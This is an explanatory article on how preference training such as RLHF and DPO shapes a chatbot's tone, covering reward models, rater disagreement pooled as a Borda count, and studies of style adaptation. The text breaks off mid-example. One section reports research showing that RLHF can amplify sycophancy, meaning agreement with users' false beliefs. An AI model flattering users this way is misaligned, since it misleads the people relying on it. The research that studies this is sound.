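# Matching a Language Model's Tone to the Situation and the User

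## How preference training works and what counts as communication style

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Companies turn these models into assistants partly through preference training, in which people compare two or more replies and the model is trained towards the ones they prefer. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Assistants trained this way tend to answer in the same friendly, orderly register whether the user is fixing a spreadsheet or writing about a death in the family. Explaining that sameness, or getting a model to vary its tone with the occasion and the person, requires a rough understanding of how the training works and a fairly exact definition of "tone".

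### One answer in three styles

Suppose a user pastes in a cover letter and asks why the employer rejected it. The letter has two visible weaknesses. It never mentions budget experience, which the advertisement asked for, and it doesn't reach the applicant's current job until the second page. A model might produce any of these replies:

> It's probably two things. The advert asked for budget experience and you don't mention any, and your current job doesn't come up until page two. I'd put both in the first paragraph.

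> I'm sorry, that's a disappointing email to get! I suspect two things held the letter back. The advert asked for budget experience, and I couldn't find any in the letter. Your current job also doesn't come up until page two. How about putting both in your first paragraph?

> The letter probably failed for two reasons:
> 1. The advertisement requests experience with budgets, and the letter mentions none.
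> 2. The letter does not mention your present position until page two.
>
> I recommend placing both in the opening paragraph.

The diagnosis, the confidence behind it and the advice are the same each time. The difference lies in communication style, meaning the manner of a reply as distinct from what it asserts. Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Style*, count five things towards it: tone, politeness, emotional colouring, directness, and the support that a speaker gives the other party. For someone who has to build or measure a model, it helps to split style into dimensions that can move separately:

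| Dimension | What varies | In the cover-letter replies |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | How far the wording leads the reader to infer friendliness and good intent | Only the second reply opens with sympathy |
| Formality | Vocabulary, contractions, social distance | "Advert" and "don't" against "advertisement" and "requests" |
| Directness | How plainly the reply gives criticism and advice | "Put both in" against "How about putting both in" |
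| Length | Words spent on the same content | 29 words in the first reply, 49 in the second |
| Formatting | Lists, headings, bold type, emojis | Only the third reply has a numbered list |
| Hedging | How often and how prominently the reply marks doubt | "Probably" against "My guess is" |

Hedging is only partly a matter of style. Swapping "probably" for "my guess is" changes the manner, but deleting the hedge turns a guess about an employer's motives into a statement of fact. Warmth can also change content. Derner and colleagues built a chatbot that guided people across a map to an embassy, with a friendly version and a direct version that followed the same fixed route. The friendly version gave encouragement, repeated instructions when people seemed confused, and occasionally remarked on a nearby landmark to build rapport. Derner and colleagues acknowledge that the two versions differ in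 more than wording. Anyone comparing styles faces the same problem, because a warm reply usually contains some sentences that the curt one lacks, and they have to decide whether those sentences count as information.

### From raw text to an assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting model can imitate a tabloid, a tax form or a condolence letter, but it hasn't been trained to act as an assistant. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions. Given the question about the cover letter, a pretrained model may well continue with another question, as if it were writing a list of forum posts.

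The next stage is fine-tuning on example conversations. The model still predicts tokens, but the text now consists of requests followed by the sort of answer the developer wants. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts at this stage and hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and judge outputs. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) got a usable assistant with far fewer examples, fine-tuning a model with 65 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on exactly 1,000.

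Zhou and colleagues wanted varied questions but stylistically uniform answers in their training data. They dropped answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange that were shorter than 1,200 characters, longer than 4,096, or written in the first person. When they wrote answers themselves, they aimed for one tone suited to a helpful assistant, often acknowledging the question before answering it. A model trained on such data already has a consistent style before anyone compares two of its replies for preference training. So if a finished chatbot uses a single register, preference training isn't necessarily the cause.

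Preference training comes after this, sometimes alongside other stages such as character training towards a personality the developer has chosen. Here, "base model" means the model at the start of preference training, though many papers use the term only for the model straight out of pretraining.

### RLHF step by step

RLHF begins with people comparing replies, which they generally find easier than writing an excellent one. Ouyang and colleagues showed each labeler a prompt with four to nine replies and asked for a ranking. A single ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

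The next job is to turn choices into scores. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every reply has a hidden score and that the chance of a person preferring one reply to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two replies, and $r$ is the score. If the warm reply about the cover letter scores one point above the curt one, the formula predicts that people will choose it 73% of the time. A gap of two points gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to the score of every reply to the same prompt doesn't change the predictions.

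The scores come from a reward model, which is a language model whose final layer has been replaced so that it takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a single number instead of text. Training adjusts it to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. The InstructGPT reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% of those made by labelers held out of training. Both figures are close to the rate at which the labelers agreed with one another, about 73%.

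Then the language model itself trains against the scores. It produces replies to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards replies that score well. The danger is that the reward model has only ever trained on a certain kind of text. Push hard enough and the language model will drift into replies that score highly and that nobody would like. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the base model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard form:

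$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\big]$$

The first term is the average score of the replies that the model in training, $\pi$, gives to prompts drawn from the dataset $D$. The second, the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence penalty, measures how far the model's distribution of replies has moved from that of the base model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as $\pi$ favours replies that the base model would rarely have produced. The penalty keeps the model to the kinds of replies that the reward model scores accurately. It also preserves variety, since without it the model can end up giving only a few high-scoring answers.

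The KL coefficient, $\beta$, sets the exchange rate between score and distance, and its effect is steep. At the exact optimum, an advantage of one point multiplies the odds of one reply over another by $e^{1/\beta}$, relative to the odds in the base model. That is a factor of about 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1, and about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. A small $\beta$ therefore means strong optimisation. (Some papers use the same letter for the inverse, so their figures need converting.)

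Direct preference optimisation (DPO) optimises the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the objective's solution to express the score in terms of the language model's own probabilities, so a developer can train the language model directly on the comparisons.

This training can change a model a great deal. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the pretrained model it came from, 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

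### Is style a superficial product of training?

Researchers disagree about what those labelers were responding to. Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use with users. Their evidence was the model trained on 1,000 examples, with no preference training. In human comparisons, it matched or beat DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time, and GPT-4 43% of the time. The GPT-4 result is mixed evidence, since people still preferred GPT-4 in most cases.

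RLHF had acquired a reputation as "just style transfer". In *Beyond “Just Style”*, an appendix to a textbook on RLHF, Nathan Lambert objects mainly to the word "just". Lambert argues that people value style for itself, which is why a retelling of familiar material can become a bestseller, and that style is closely tied to the information it conveys. Making a model more fun to use therefore adds value. Lambert's example is Meta's Llama 3, which did very well on Arena, a site where visitors vote between replies from anonymous models. Lambert attributes this to Llama 3 having a more succinct and clever personality than its rivals.

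The appendix also prints answers from two models in the Tülu 3 family to the question of what RLHF is. The model with fine-tuning alone gives four paragraphs of prose. The model that also went through DPO gives a short introduction, a numbered list with bold labels, a bulleted list of applications and a numbered list of challenges. Lambert describes the information as similar and attributes the added structure and length to preference training. That is broadly right, but the longer answer also covers inverse reinforcement learning, which the shorter one leaves out, so the two differ in content as well as style. Lambert does not defend everything that the training does. The appendix calls the mix of length, heavy formatting and emojis "chattiness", and it reports that developers who pursued it sometimes made their models worse at mathematics and coding.

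People disagreed about the hypothesis partly because it was vague. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made it measurable by asking how long a program one must add to a pretrained model to reach a given level of performance. On some tasks, 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, was enough for strong results. They also found that reaching the best performance with only a pretrained model typically took programs of megabytes or even gigabytes, and that training after pretraining cut this by several orders of magnitude.

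"Superficial" in the 2026 sense means that adaptation adds little information, while Lambert's claim is about how much people value the result, so both can be true. The finding is mildly encouraging for tone, because if a pretrained model can already write in every register, moving it from one to another should take little added information. But the tasks were mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, so applying the finding to tone is an extrapolation.

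### What a tone can follow

A model can change its tone in response to the situation, an explicit instruction, or a prediction of what the particular user likes. The situation is what the conversation itself shows about the task, the stakes, the mood and the setting. A user who writes "This is my eleventh rejection and I'm running out of savings" needs a different opening from one who writes "I'm collecting bad examples for a careers class", even if both attach the same letter. An explicit instruction, such as "be blunt, skip the pleasantries", may come from the user or from the company that runs the chatbot. The model relies on a prediction when, for example, the user has given no instruction and the message offers no clues, but past conversations suggest that they find sympathetic openings irritating.

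The score $r(x,y)$ in the formulas above depends on the conversation $x$ and the reply $y$, and $x$ includes the situation. An ordinary reward model can therefore learn that sympathy raises the score after an eleventh rejection and lowers it for the careers teacher, if the comparisons include such cases and labelers' choices reflect the difference. Instructions are also part of $x$, and training makes models more likely to follow them. The InstructGPT models kept to explicit constraints, such as a two-paragraph limit, more often than GPT-3 did.

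$r(x,y)$ can reflect a user's taste only as far as $x$ reveals it. A curt message may hint that the user likes curt answers. But if two people send identical words and one wants a warm reply while the other wants a blunt one, $r(x,y)$ gives each reply the same score for both people, and more comparisons of the same kind will not change that. DPO has the same limit because its implicit score also depends only on $x$ and $y$. Distinguishing the two people requires either a personalised reward model, which takes a further input that identifies or describes the user, or adding what is known about the user to the conversation.

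The labelers for InstructGPT had not written the prompts and could not see where a reply would be read. Information like this, which bears on a choice but never reaches the reward model, is called hidden context. The labelers disagreed on roughly a quarter of comparisons. Most comparisons went to a single labeler to save money, so the data can't show how much of the disagreement came from carelessness and how much from stable differences in taste. Ouyang and colleagues doubted that the average labeler's preference was always the right target, and suggested training models that could be conditioned on the preferences of particular groups.

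A chatbot's tone can therefore fail to suit the user for two different reasons. If it opens the same way for the desperate applicant and the careers teacher, the relevant facts were in the input, so the fault lies in the training examples, the raters' choices or the optimisation. Two applicants who type the same message but want different things may get the same reply because an ordinary reward model had no information to distinguish them.

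## Deciding what tone fits, and measuring whether a model provides it

A developer can't fix a chatbot's tone without deciding what it should be. Linguists studied how people choose their tone long before chatbots existed, and their main theories imply different requirements for a model.

### How people adjust to the occasion and the listener

A register is a variety of language used in a particular kind of situation. A doctor might write "pt c/o chest pain" in the notes but ask the patient, "Where does it hurt?" The linguist Michael Halliday traced such differences to the activity (field), the relationship between the people (tenor) and the channel (mode). If register alone determined the right tone, a chatbot's tone would depend on the task and the stakes, and two users in the same situation would get much the same tone. One reply might also need two registers. When a user asks for help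 with a condolence letter, the letter should be solemn, but the chatbot's note about where to put the date needn't be.

Allan Bell's theory of audience design (1984) holds that speakers adjust their style mainly to suit their listeners. Bell studied newsreaders who worked for two New Zealand radio stations in the same building. They pronounced the "t" in words like "better" more like a "d" on the local station than on the national one. The speaker, the studio and the kind of news were the same, so the audience was the most likely cause. On this view, a chatbot should vary its tone between users even when they ask for the same thing. Bell thought third parties also have some influence on style, and chatbots often write for third parties. For example, if a user asks for help writing a complaint about a leak, both the user and the landlord will read the draft.

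Howard Giles's communication accommodation theory, which dates from the 1970s, describes how people adjust to each other during a conversation. They often converge on each other's vocabulary, pace and formality when they want approval or less social distance, and they diverge to mark a difference. A chatbot that accommodated would shorten its replies for a user who sends short messages. It shouldn't simply mirror the user, though, because an angry customer rarely wants an angry reply. People can also overaccommodate, as when someone talks to an elderly stranger as if to a child.

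In practice, the theories differ most in the information the model needs. The model can usually infer the register from the request. Accommodation requires a few messages in the user's own words. Audience design may need facts about the user that never appear in the conversation.

### A friendly guide and a curt one

Whether the choice of tone helps users is a separate question. The embassy experiment by Derner and colleagues tests this fairly directly, because it measured both how people felt about the conversation and whether they found the embassy. Participants had to imagine arriving in a strange city without their phone or documents. They had eight minutes to identify the embassy among 15 buildings on a map. Of the 470 participants, all in the United States, 155 talked to the friendly chatbot, 157 talked to the direct one, and 158 got written instructions with no chatbot. Both chatbots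 ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

On average, users in the stranded-traveller scenario were more satisfied with the friendly chatbot than with the direct one, though the situation might suggest they would want brisk directions. Satisfaction averaged 101.9 for the friendly chatbot and 95.9 for the direct one, on a scale from 19 to 133. The effect was small to moderate, with style accounting for only about 3% of the variation in satisfaction. The gap in success was more striking, with 76% of the friendly chatbot's users finding the embassy against 62% of the direct one's. The two groups gave similar answers when asked how natural the conversation felt, how much the chatbot had helped, and whether they would rather have asked a person.

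The group with written instructions did best. Derner and colleagues suggest that composing questions and reading conversational replies takes effort that a simple task doesn't justify. But the prompts may also explain the result. The written instructions contained every detail needed to tell similar buildings apart, such as the fact that the right castle has four towers, while both chatbots were told to give those details only when asked. The direct chatbot was also told not to suggest any follow-up or clarification, a restriction the friendly one didn't have. Some of the 14-point gap between the chatbots may therefore come from what they offered to explain, although their users sent similar numbers of messages. The direct prompt also asked for "curt" replies, so the experiment compares warmth with curtness. A neutral professional tone might have done as well as the friendly one.

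People who often used chatbots were more satisfied but less likely to find the embassy, and finding it made no reliable difference to satisfaction, so satisfaction can't be used to measure success. Derner and colleagues also checked whether users adapted their writing style to the chatbot's and found little sign of it. On a measure of style similarity where 1 means identical, the two chatbots scored 0.42 against each other, while the two groups of users scored 0.99. Users did echo a few features, such as numbers, but that is hard to avoid when discussing how many blocks to walk.

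The effect of style didn't differ reliably between men and women. Derner and colleagues advise against choosing a style based on gender and would rather let users choose.

### What people ask for

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed users' stated preferences using PRISM, a survey in which 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote a few sentences on how an AI model should behave. They sorted the answers by the values mentioned. Truthfulness was by far the most common, at 49%, compared with 23% for a category covering friendliness, kindness and support, and 22% for politeness.

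These figures are weak evidence about how many people *like* a friendly chatbot. Answers averaged 40 words, so people wrote whatever came to mind first, and someone who didn't mention friendliness may still enjoy it. The friendliness category also included people who had only asked for a helpful AI. Two people coding the same answers agreed only moderately (0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The coding scheme didn't track requests for brevity or particular styles of language, so we can't tell from the study how many people want shorter or plainer replies.

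The survey is better evidence that users disagree. About 15% of respondents brought up whether an AI should seem human. Of those, 57% wanted it to, 33% didn't, and the rest had mixed views. One respondent asked for "Gen Z lingo", while others wanted a distant, machine-like tone. A warm, humanlike default would please more of these people than it annoyed, but the objectors make up about 5% of the whole sample, and 5% of a popular product's users is a lot of people. Some requests were conditional, such as one that the AI never sound human "unless otherwise asked". The survey question had encouraged this by mentioning that behaviour might vary between professional help and storytelling.

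One person can also want different tones at different times. *LikeBench* (Rahman, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for how well models adapt to individual users, includes simulated users whose preferences vary in this way, along with some who are always formal or always casual. The "Formal at Work" user wants strictly formal language in professional contexts and a relaxed style, perhaps with emojis, everywhere else. Another type is blunt when giving criticism and diplomatic the rest of the time, while its opposite softens only negative feedback. Yet another wants short replies in casual chat and long ones about technical problems.

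A language model proposed these categories and the researchers curated them, so they show which preferences are plausible but not how common each one is. A user profile that records only "prefers casual language" will be wrong about the "Formal at Work" user for much of the day, so the target tone has to be set for each combination of user and situation.

### Three kinds of uniformity

People who complain that a chatbot always sounds the same may mean different things. It may give nearly the same reply each time someone submits the same prompt. It may use the same tone with someone who is grieving as with someone who needs help with a spreadsheet. Or it may ignore differences between users, opening with sympathy as often for those who hate it as for those who love it.

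A model can have any of these faults without the others. A model that always gives the same solemn reply to news of a death and the same cheerful reply to news of a birth is repetitive, but its tone fits the situation. Another could produce a hundred differently worded replies that are all equally chirpy. The remedies also differ. Verbalized sampling, which involves prompting a model for several candidate replies with their probabilities, is meant to reduce repetition and won't necessarily give a particular user the right tone.

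Telling the faults apart takes a grid. The auditor picks some situations and some users, runs every combination several times, and has raters score each reply on one dimension of style at a time, without knowing which user or situation it was for. The score of reply $k$ to user $u$ in situation $s$ then breaks down as

$$y_{suk} = \mu + a_s + b_u + c_{su} + e_{suk}$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all replies, $a_s$ is the shift due to the situation, $b_u$ the shift due to the user, $c_{su}$ the extra shift for that user in that situation, and $e_{suk}$ the chance variation between repeated replies. The "Formal at Work" user is the reason for including $c_{su}$.

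The model must have some way of telling the users apart, such as a profile or past conversations. Otherwise $b_u$ and $c_{su}$ are zero by construction, and the limit the audit finds is one the auditor imposed.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. Mara likes formality only at work, and Jon never likes it. Each asks the chatbot twice about a work contract and twice about a weekend barbecue, and raters score the replies for formality from 1 to 7.

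| Situation | User | Target | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Mara | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Contract | Jon | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Barbecue | Mara | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Barbecue | Jon | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The average of all eight replies is 4.5. Squaring each reply's distance from 4.5 and adding up the results gives 18, which is the total variation to explain.

Contract replies average 5.5 and barbecue replies 3.5, so each situation is one point from the overall average. Over eight replies, that accounts for 8 × 1² = 8. Mara's replies average 5 and Jon's 4, which accounts for 8 × 0.5² = 2. The combination of user and situation accounts for nothing, because Mara's replies average exactly one point more formal than Jon's in both situations. The remaining 8 is chance, since each reply is one point from the average of its pair. Out of the total of 18, the situation accounts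 for 44%, the user for 11%, the combination for 0% and chance for 44%.

The replies show no sign that the chatbot adapts to its users, because the user's share is no larger than noise alone would be expected to produce. Random variation creates some difference between any two averages. Here, the chance variation of 8 comes from four pairs of replies, or 2 per pair, and noise would be expected to contribute the same amount, 2, to the user's share. The situation's share is four times what noise would give, which suggests the chatbot may adapt to the situation, but eight replies are far too few to rely on. A real audit needs many more replies per combination, and many more users and situations.

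The split also can't show whether the tone moved in the right direction. A chatbot that was formal about barbecues and slangy about contracts would get the same 44%. To check direction, the auditor has to compare the averages with the targets. They differ by 0, 3, 2 and 1 points, or 1.5 on average, and the largest gap is in Jon's contract advice, which is three points too formal. The combination of user and situation accounts for a third of the variation in the targets but none in the replies, so this chatbot has missed that Mara's tone should change differently between situations than Jon's.

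Percentages from different audits are comparable only if the audits use similar grids. The situation will get a larger share in a grid of funerals and birthday parties than in a grid of two work emails, whatever the model. The auditor should also compare the wording of repeated replies, because a style score can't detect repetition. Ten different jokes may all score 2 for formality, and so may the same joke told ten times.

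### Do models have only one tone?

*Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) came close to testing the situation half of such a grid. It used 208 scenarios in which someone asks for an opinion on a poem, a presentation or something similar. Each scenario included the speaker's true opinion, rated from zero to three hearts. Three quarters also included a goal, which was to be informative, to make the other person feel good, or both. People and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) wrote what the speaker would say.

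The models did vary their tone. Raters saw two replies, one written for the stated goal and one for a different goal. They picked the matching reply 75% of the time when models had written both, and 66% when people had. Zhao (2026), in a thesis also called *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, trained a classifier to guess the goal from the reply. It was right about 70% of the time for models' replies and about 40% for people's, compared with 25% for random guessing. Zhao and Hawkins read the difference as a sign that models use more stereotyped strategies, with a recognisable formula for each goal, while people are kind in many different ways. Raters still preferred the models' replies to people's in 66% of direct comparisons.

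These models could therefore use several tones, at least when the prompt named the goal and asked what a character would say. An ordinary user does neither, so the scenarios with no stated goal are better evidence of the models' defaults. In a multiple-choice version of the task, GPT-4o's choices without a goal correlated almost perfectly with its choices when the goal was to be informative (0.99), and much less with its choices when the goal was to be kind (0.31). The premise that chatbots are friendly by default therefore doesn't describe GPT-4o's behaviour on this task very well. Llama 3.3 70B came closest to balancing informativeness and kindness.

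The models were all cautious, though. Politeness researchers distinguish positive politeness, which builds rapport through compliments and interest, from negative politeness, which uses hedges and indirectness to avoid imposing on people. People hedged less as their opinion improved, but the models kept hedging even when they had something nice to say. Zhao and Hawkins worry that listeners will hear hedged praise as faint praise, though they haven't tested this. If they are right, part of what people hear as a uniform chatbot voice is too much negative politeness, which making the model warmer wouldn't fix.

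All three models are now old, and the study didn't vary the user. Rahman and colleagues varied the user and tested slightly newer models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet simulated 50 users, each of whom had ten sessions of five turns with each tested model. The tested models saw the conversation but not the user's profile. After each turn, the simulated user scored the reply from 1 to 5 on seven measures. Average scores for matching the user's formality ranged from 2.45 for Qwen3 235B to 4.04 for GPT-5. GPT-5 did less well at matching the length users wanted (3.49, against 3.95 for Claude Sonnet 4), because it often wrote long, thorough replies to users who preferred short ones.

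As the models learned more about a user, their overall scores mostly rose over the first three sessions, then fell for all five models over the next three, when the conversations became harder. Memory didn't limit the scores, since Qwen3 recalled more facts about its users than DeepSeek R1 did, and more accurately, but scored much lower overall.

A language model played the users and also graded the replies, and the researchers checked the results against human judgement by reading outputs for five of the 50 profiles. The scores also measure how well each reply suits its user, not whether the model changes its tone between users. A model that used one moderate tone for everyone could therefore score fairly well, because that tone would never be far wrong. Comparing replies to different users would show whether the model had adapted its tone.

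### Tone over a conversation, and habits that persist

A model might also begin in the right tone and slide back to its default after a few turns. *CONVODRIFT* (Kotalawala, Dilranga and colleagues, 2026) covers changes of tone that the user requests, not this kind of drift. In its 15,727 synthetic conversations, GPT-4.1-mini drafts an email, a social media post or a greeting and then revises it over five more turns. Word overlap between successive drafts, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.61 when a request left the tone alone and 0.43 when it changed the tone. The meaning mostly survived, with an average similarity of 0.85 between the first draft and the last.

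That again shows a model changing tone on request. To find out whether tone slips without a request, an auditor could state a preference once, carry on with ordinary requests, and score each reply. The dataset also suggests that it is harder to vary style while holding content fixed in some kinds of text. Similarity of meaning was 0.91 for business emails but only 0.77 for quotes and good wishes. A birthday message has little content apart from its tone, so it may be impossible to change the tone without changing the content.

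Models keep some habits in almost any situation. Linguists call one person's characteristic way of using language an idiolect, and models have something similar. Zhao's classifiers could tell the models' replies from people's about 83% of the time, even though the replies were short and answered the same scenarios. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) counted two such habits in 1,000-word essays by twelve models. They were the use of Markdown, a simple markup for headings, bullet points and bold type, and the use of em dashes, which many readers take as a sign of machine writing.

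Em dash use varied widely between models. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 per 1,000 words and Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1, while two Llama models used none. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.2, but individual essays ranged from 0.3 to 17, so a high count doesn't show that a model wrote the text. Models also responded differently to an instruction to write plain prose without Markdown. Headings and bullets nearly disappeared from every model's essays. Claude Opus 4.6 also nearly stopped using em dashes (0.2 per 1,000 words), but GPT-4.1 still used 9.1. GPT-5.4, a later model, used only 1.4 without the instruction, and no Markdown with or without it.

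Freeburg's theory is that models learn to favor visible structure from Markdown-heavy training text, and that RLHF then strengthens or weakens the habit, depending on the company. On this theory, an instruction to avoid formatting doesn't suppress em dashes because they are also ordinary punctuation. The counts are consistent with this, but as Freeburg acknowledges, they can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of other things companies do differently after pretraining. Llama 3.1 8B was the only model that could be compared with its pretrained version. The training that turned it into an assistant reduced the Markdown features across ten essays from 28 to five, and the em dashes from four to none.

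## How preference training can turn a majority taste into one tone for everyone

Freeburg's counts show that models have different habits of style, but not how thousands of raters' choices could produce one habit. Part of the explanation is mathematical, since preference training can give everyone the majority's favourite tone even if every rater is careful and the training follows its formulas exactly.

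### Pooling raters who disagree

The raters' identities are hidden context, so an ordinary reward model has to give each reply a single score even when raters disagree about it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model trained on such data ranks replies by their Borda count, a quantity borrowed from an 18th-century voting rule. A reply's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other candidates:

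$$\mathrm{BC}(y) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{y' \in A} P(y \succ y')$$

Here $A$ is the set of candidate replies to one prompt, and $P(y \succ y')$ is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers $y$ to $y'$.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the reward model's scores rank replies by Borda count, which is a reply's actual average win rate against its opponents. Training adjusts each reply's score until the average win rate the reward model predicts for it equals its Borda count. Because a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, the two rankings must match.

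This rule doesn't always pick the majority's favourite. Suppose 60% of raters rank three replies, from best to worst, as warm, neutral, blunt, and the other 40% rank them as neutral, blunt, warm.

| Reply | Against warm | Against neutral | Against blunt | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Neutral | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Blunt | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The neutral reply scores highest, although most raters prefer the warm one. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda favours broadly acceptable replies, and that its critics complain it therefore favours bland replies over distinctive ones.

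The result also depends on which replies are in the comparison. If we add three paraphrases of the warm reply, and raters are indifferent between the versions, each warm reply now wins 54% of the time and the neutral one wins 52%, though nobody's taste has changed. This matters because the candidates usually come from a language model, and language models tend to write many versions of the same few things. A tone can therefore score higher because it is common among the candidates. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to replies with many near-duplicates, but someone has to decide how similar two replies must be to count as duplicates.

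Many developers also collect several votes on a comparison and keep only the majority's choice. This changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks each reply by how many others it beats in a majority vote. The warm reply then comes first because it beats both of the others.

A comparison also doesn't record how much the rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and is trained on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention them less. The students who need the money lose far more than the majority gains. Tone could work the same way, because a user who finds sympathy slightly tiresome counts as much as one whom a brusque reply would really hurt.

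Siththaranjan and colleagues found conditions under which the ranking matches average benefit. One is that hidden context shifts the value of each reply independently, with the same distribution for every reply. That might describe carelessness, but it describes taste poorly, since someone who likes warmth will probably like it in every warm reply. The researchers also proved that no method can always recover average benefit from such comparisons, however many there are.

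In an experiment on real data, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labels showing which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, the model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness judgements. They also built a reward model that gives each reply a range of scores instead of a single number. The range can reveal that raters disagree about a reply, but not what each user wants.

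The Borda theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any score to any reply. Halpern and colleagues' version relaxes the second assumption by letting candidates come from any distribution. The third assumption is harder to relax. A real reward model scores every reply with one shared set of parameters, and Halpern and colleagues review proofs that such a model can score a reply below an alternative even when every rater prefers the reply.

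The theorem also applies to each prompt separately, so it does not require a bereaved user and a user with a broken spreadsheet to get the same tone.

### How optimisation enlarges a small preference

The reward model's scores might differ only slightly. The next stage of training can turn that slight difference into a large one. At the exact optimum of the RLHF objective, the trained model's probability of giving a reply is

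$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over the base model's replies and makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula is sometimes called an exponential tilt. It starts from the base model's habits and multiplies each reply's probability by a weight that grows exponentially with its score.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used the formula to work out when training makes a trait more common. Their subject was agreement with users' false beliefs, but the theorem holds for any trait that can be measured on a bounded scale. Let $g$ be 1 if a reply is friendly and 0 if it isn't. Then

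$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

The left side is the change in how often the model is friendly. The right side is the covariance between friendliness and the exponential weight, across the replies that the base model would write. (Shapira and colleagues use $\beta$ for the inverse, so their formula looks slightly different.) Friendliness therefore increases exactly when the base model's friendly replies carry more weight, on average, than its other replies. This can happen even if nobody wants a friendlier chatbot, because friendly replies may score higher for another reason, such as being more complete.

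When optimisation is weak, training changes the model's average friendliness by roughly $1/\beta$ times the covariance between friendliness and score, so the direction of the change depends on whether friendlier replies score higher on average. When optimisation is strong, a few exceptional replies can determine the direction. Suppose every curt reply scores 0, 95% of warm replies score −0.5, and the other 5% score 2. Warm replies score lower on average. If the base model is warm 30% of the time, training with $\beta = 1$ lowers that to 29%. With $\beta = 0.1$, nearly every reply is warm, because the model has learned to write the warm replies that score 2.

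A developer can get a similar effect without further training by using best-of-N, drawing N replies and returning the one that the reward model scores highest. Suppose 30% of replies are warm and every warm reply scores slightly higher than every curt one. With ten draws, the user gets a warm reply whenever at least one of the ten is warm, which happens 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰), regardless of how much higher the warm replies score.

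Shapira and colleagues tested whether the effect goes in the predicted direction, using best-of-N sampling on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. They first found that public reward models gave agreement a higher average score than correction on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Drawing more replies made the chosen reply more likely to agree with the user on those prompts and less likely on the others. This is good evidence for the mechanism, although the studies cited here don't include the same test on warmth.

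The theorem assumes that training reaches the exact optimum for every prompt, and the related results about where the scores come from assume unlimited data. Real training stops early and uses a limited model, so the formula predicts the direction of the pressure more reliably than its final effect.

### A worked example with grief and technical questions

Putting pooling and amplification together shows how much depends on whether the reward model uses the situation. The numbers are invented. Suppose each prompt has two possible replies, one warm and one curt, and the base model gives the warm one 30% of the time. In 37.5% of prompts the user is grieving, and 85% of raters prefer the warm reply. The rest are technical questions, where only 45% do. Over all the prompts, the share preferring warmth is

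$$0.375 \times 0.85 + 0.625 \times 0.45 = 0.60$$

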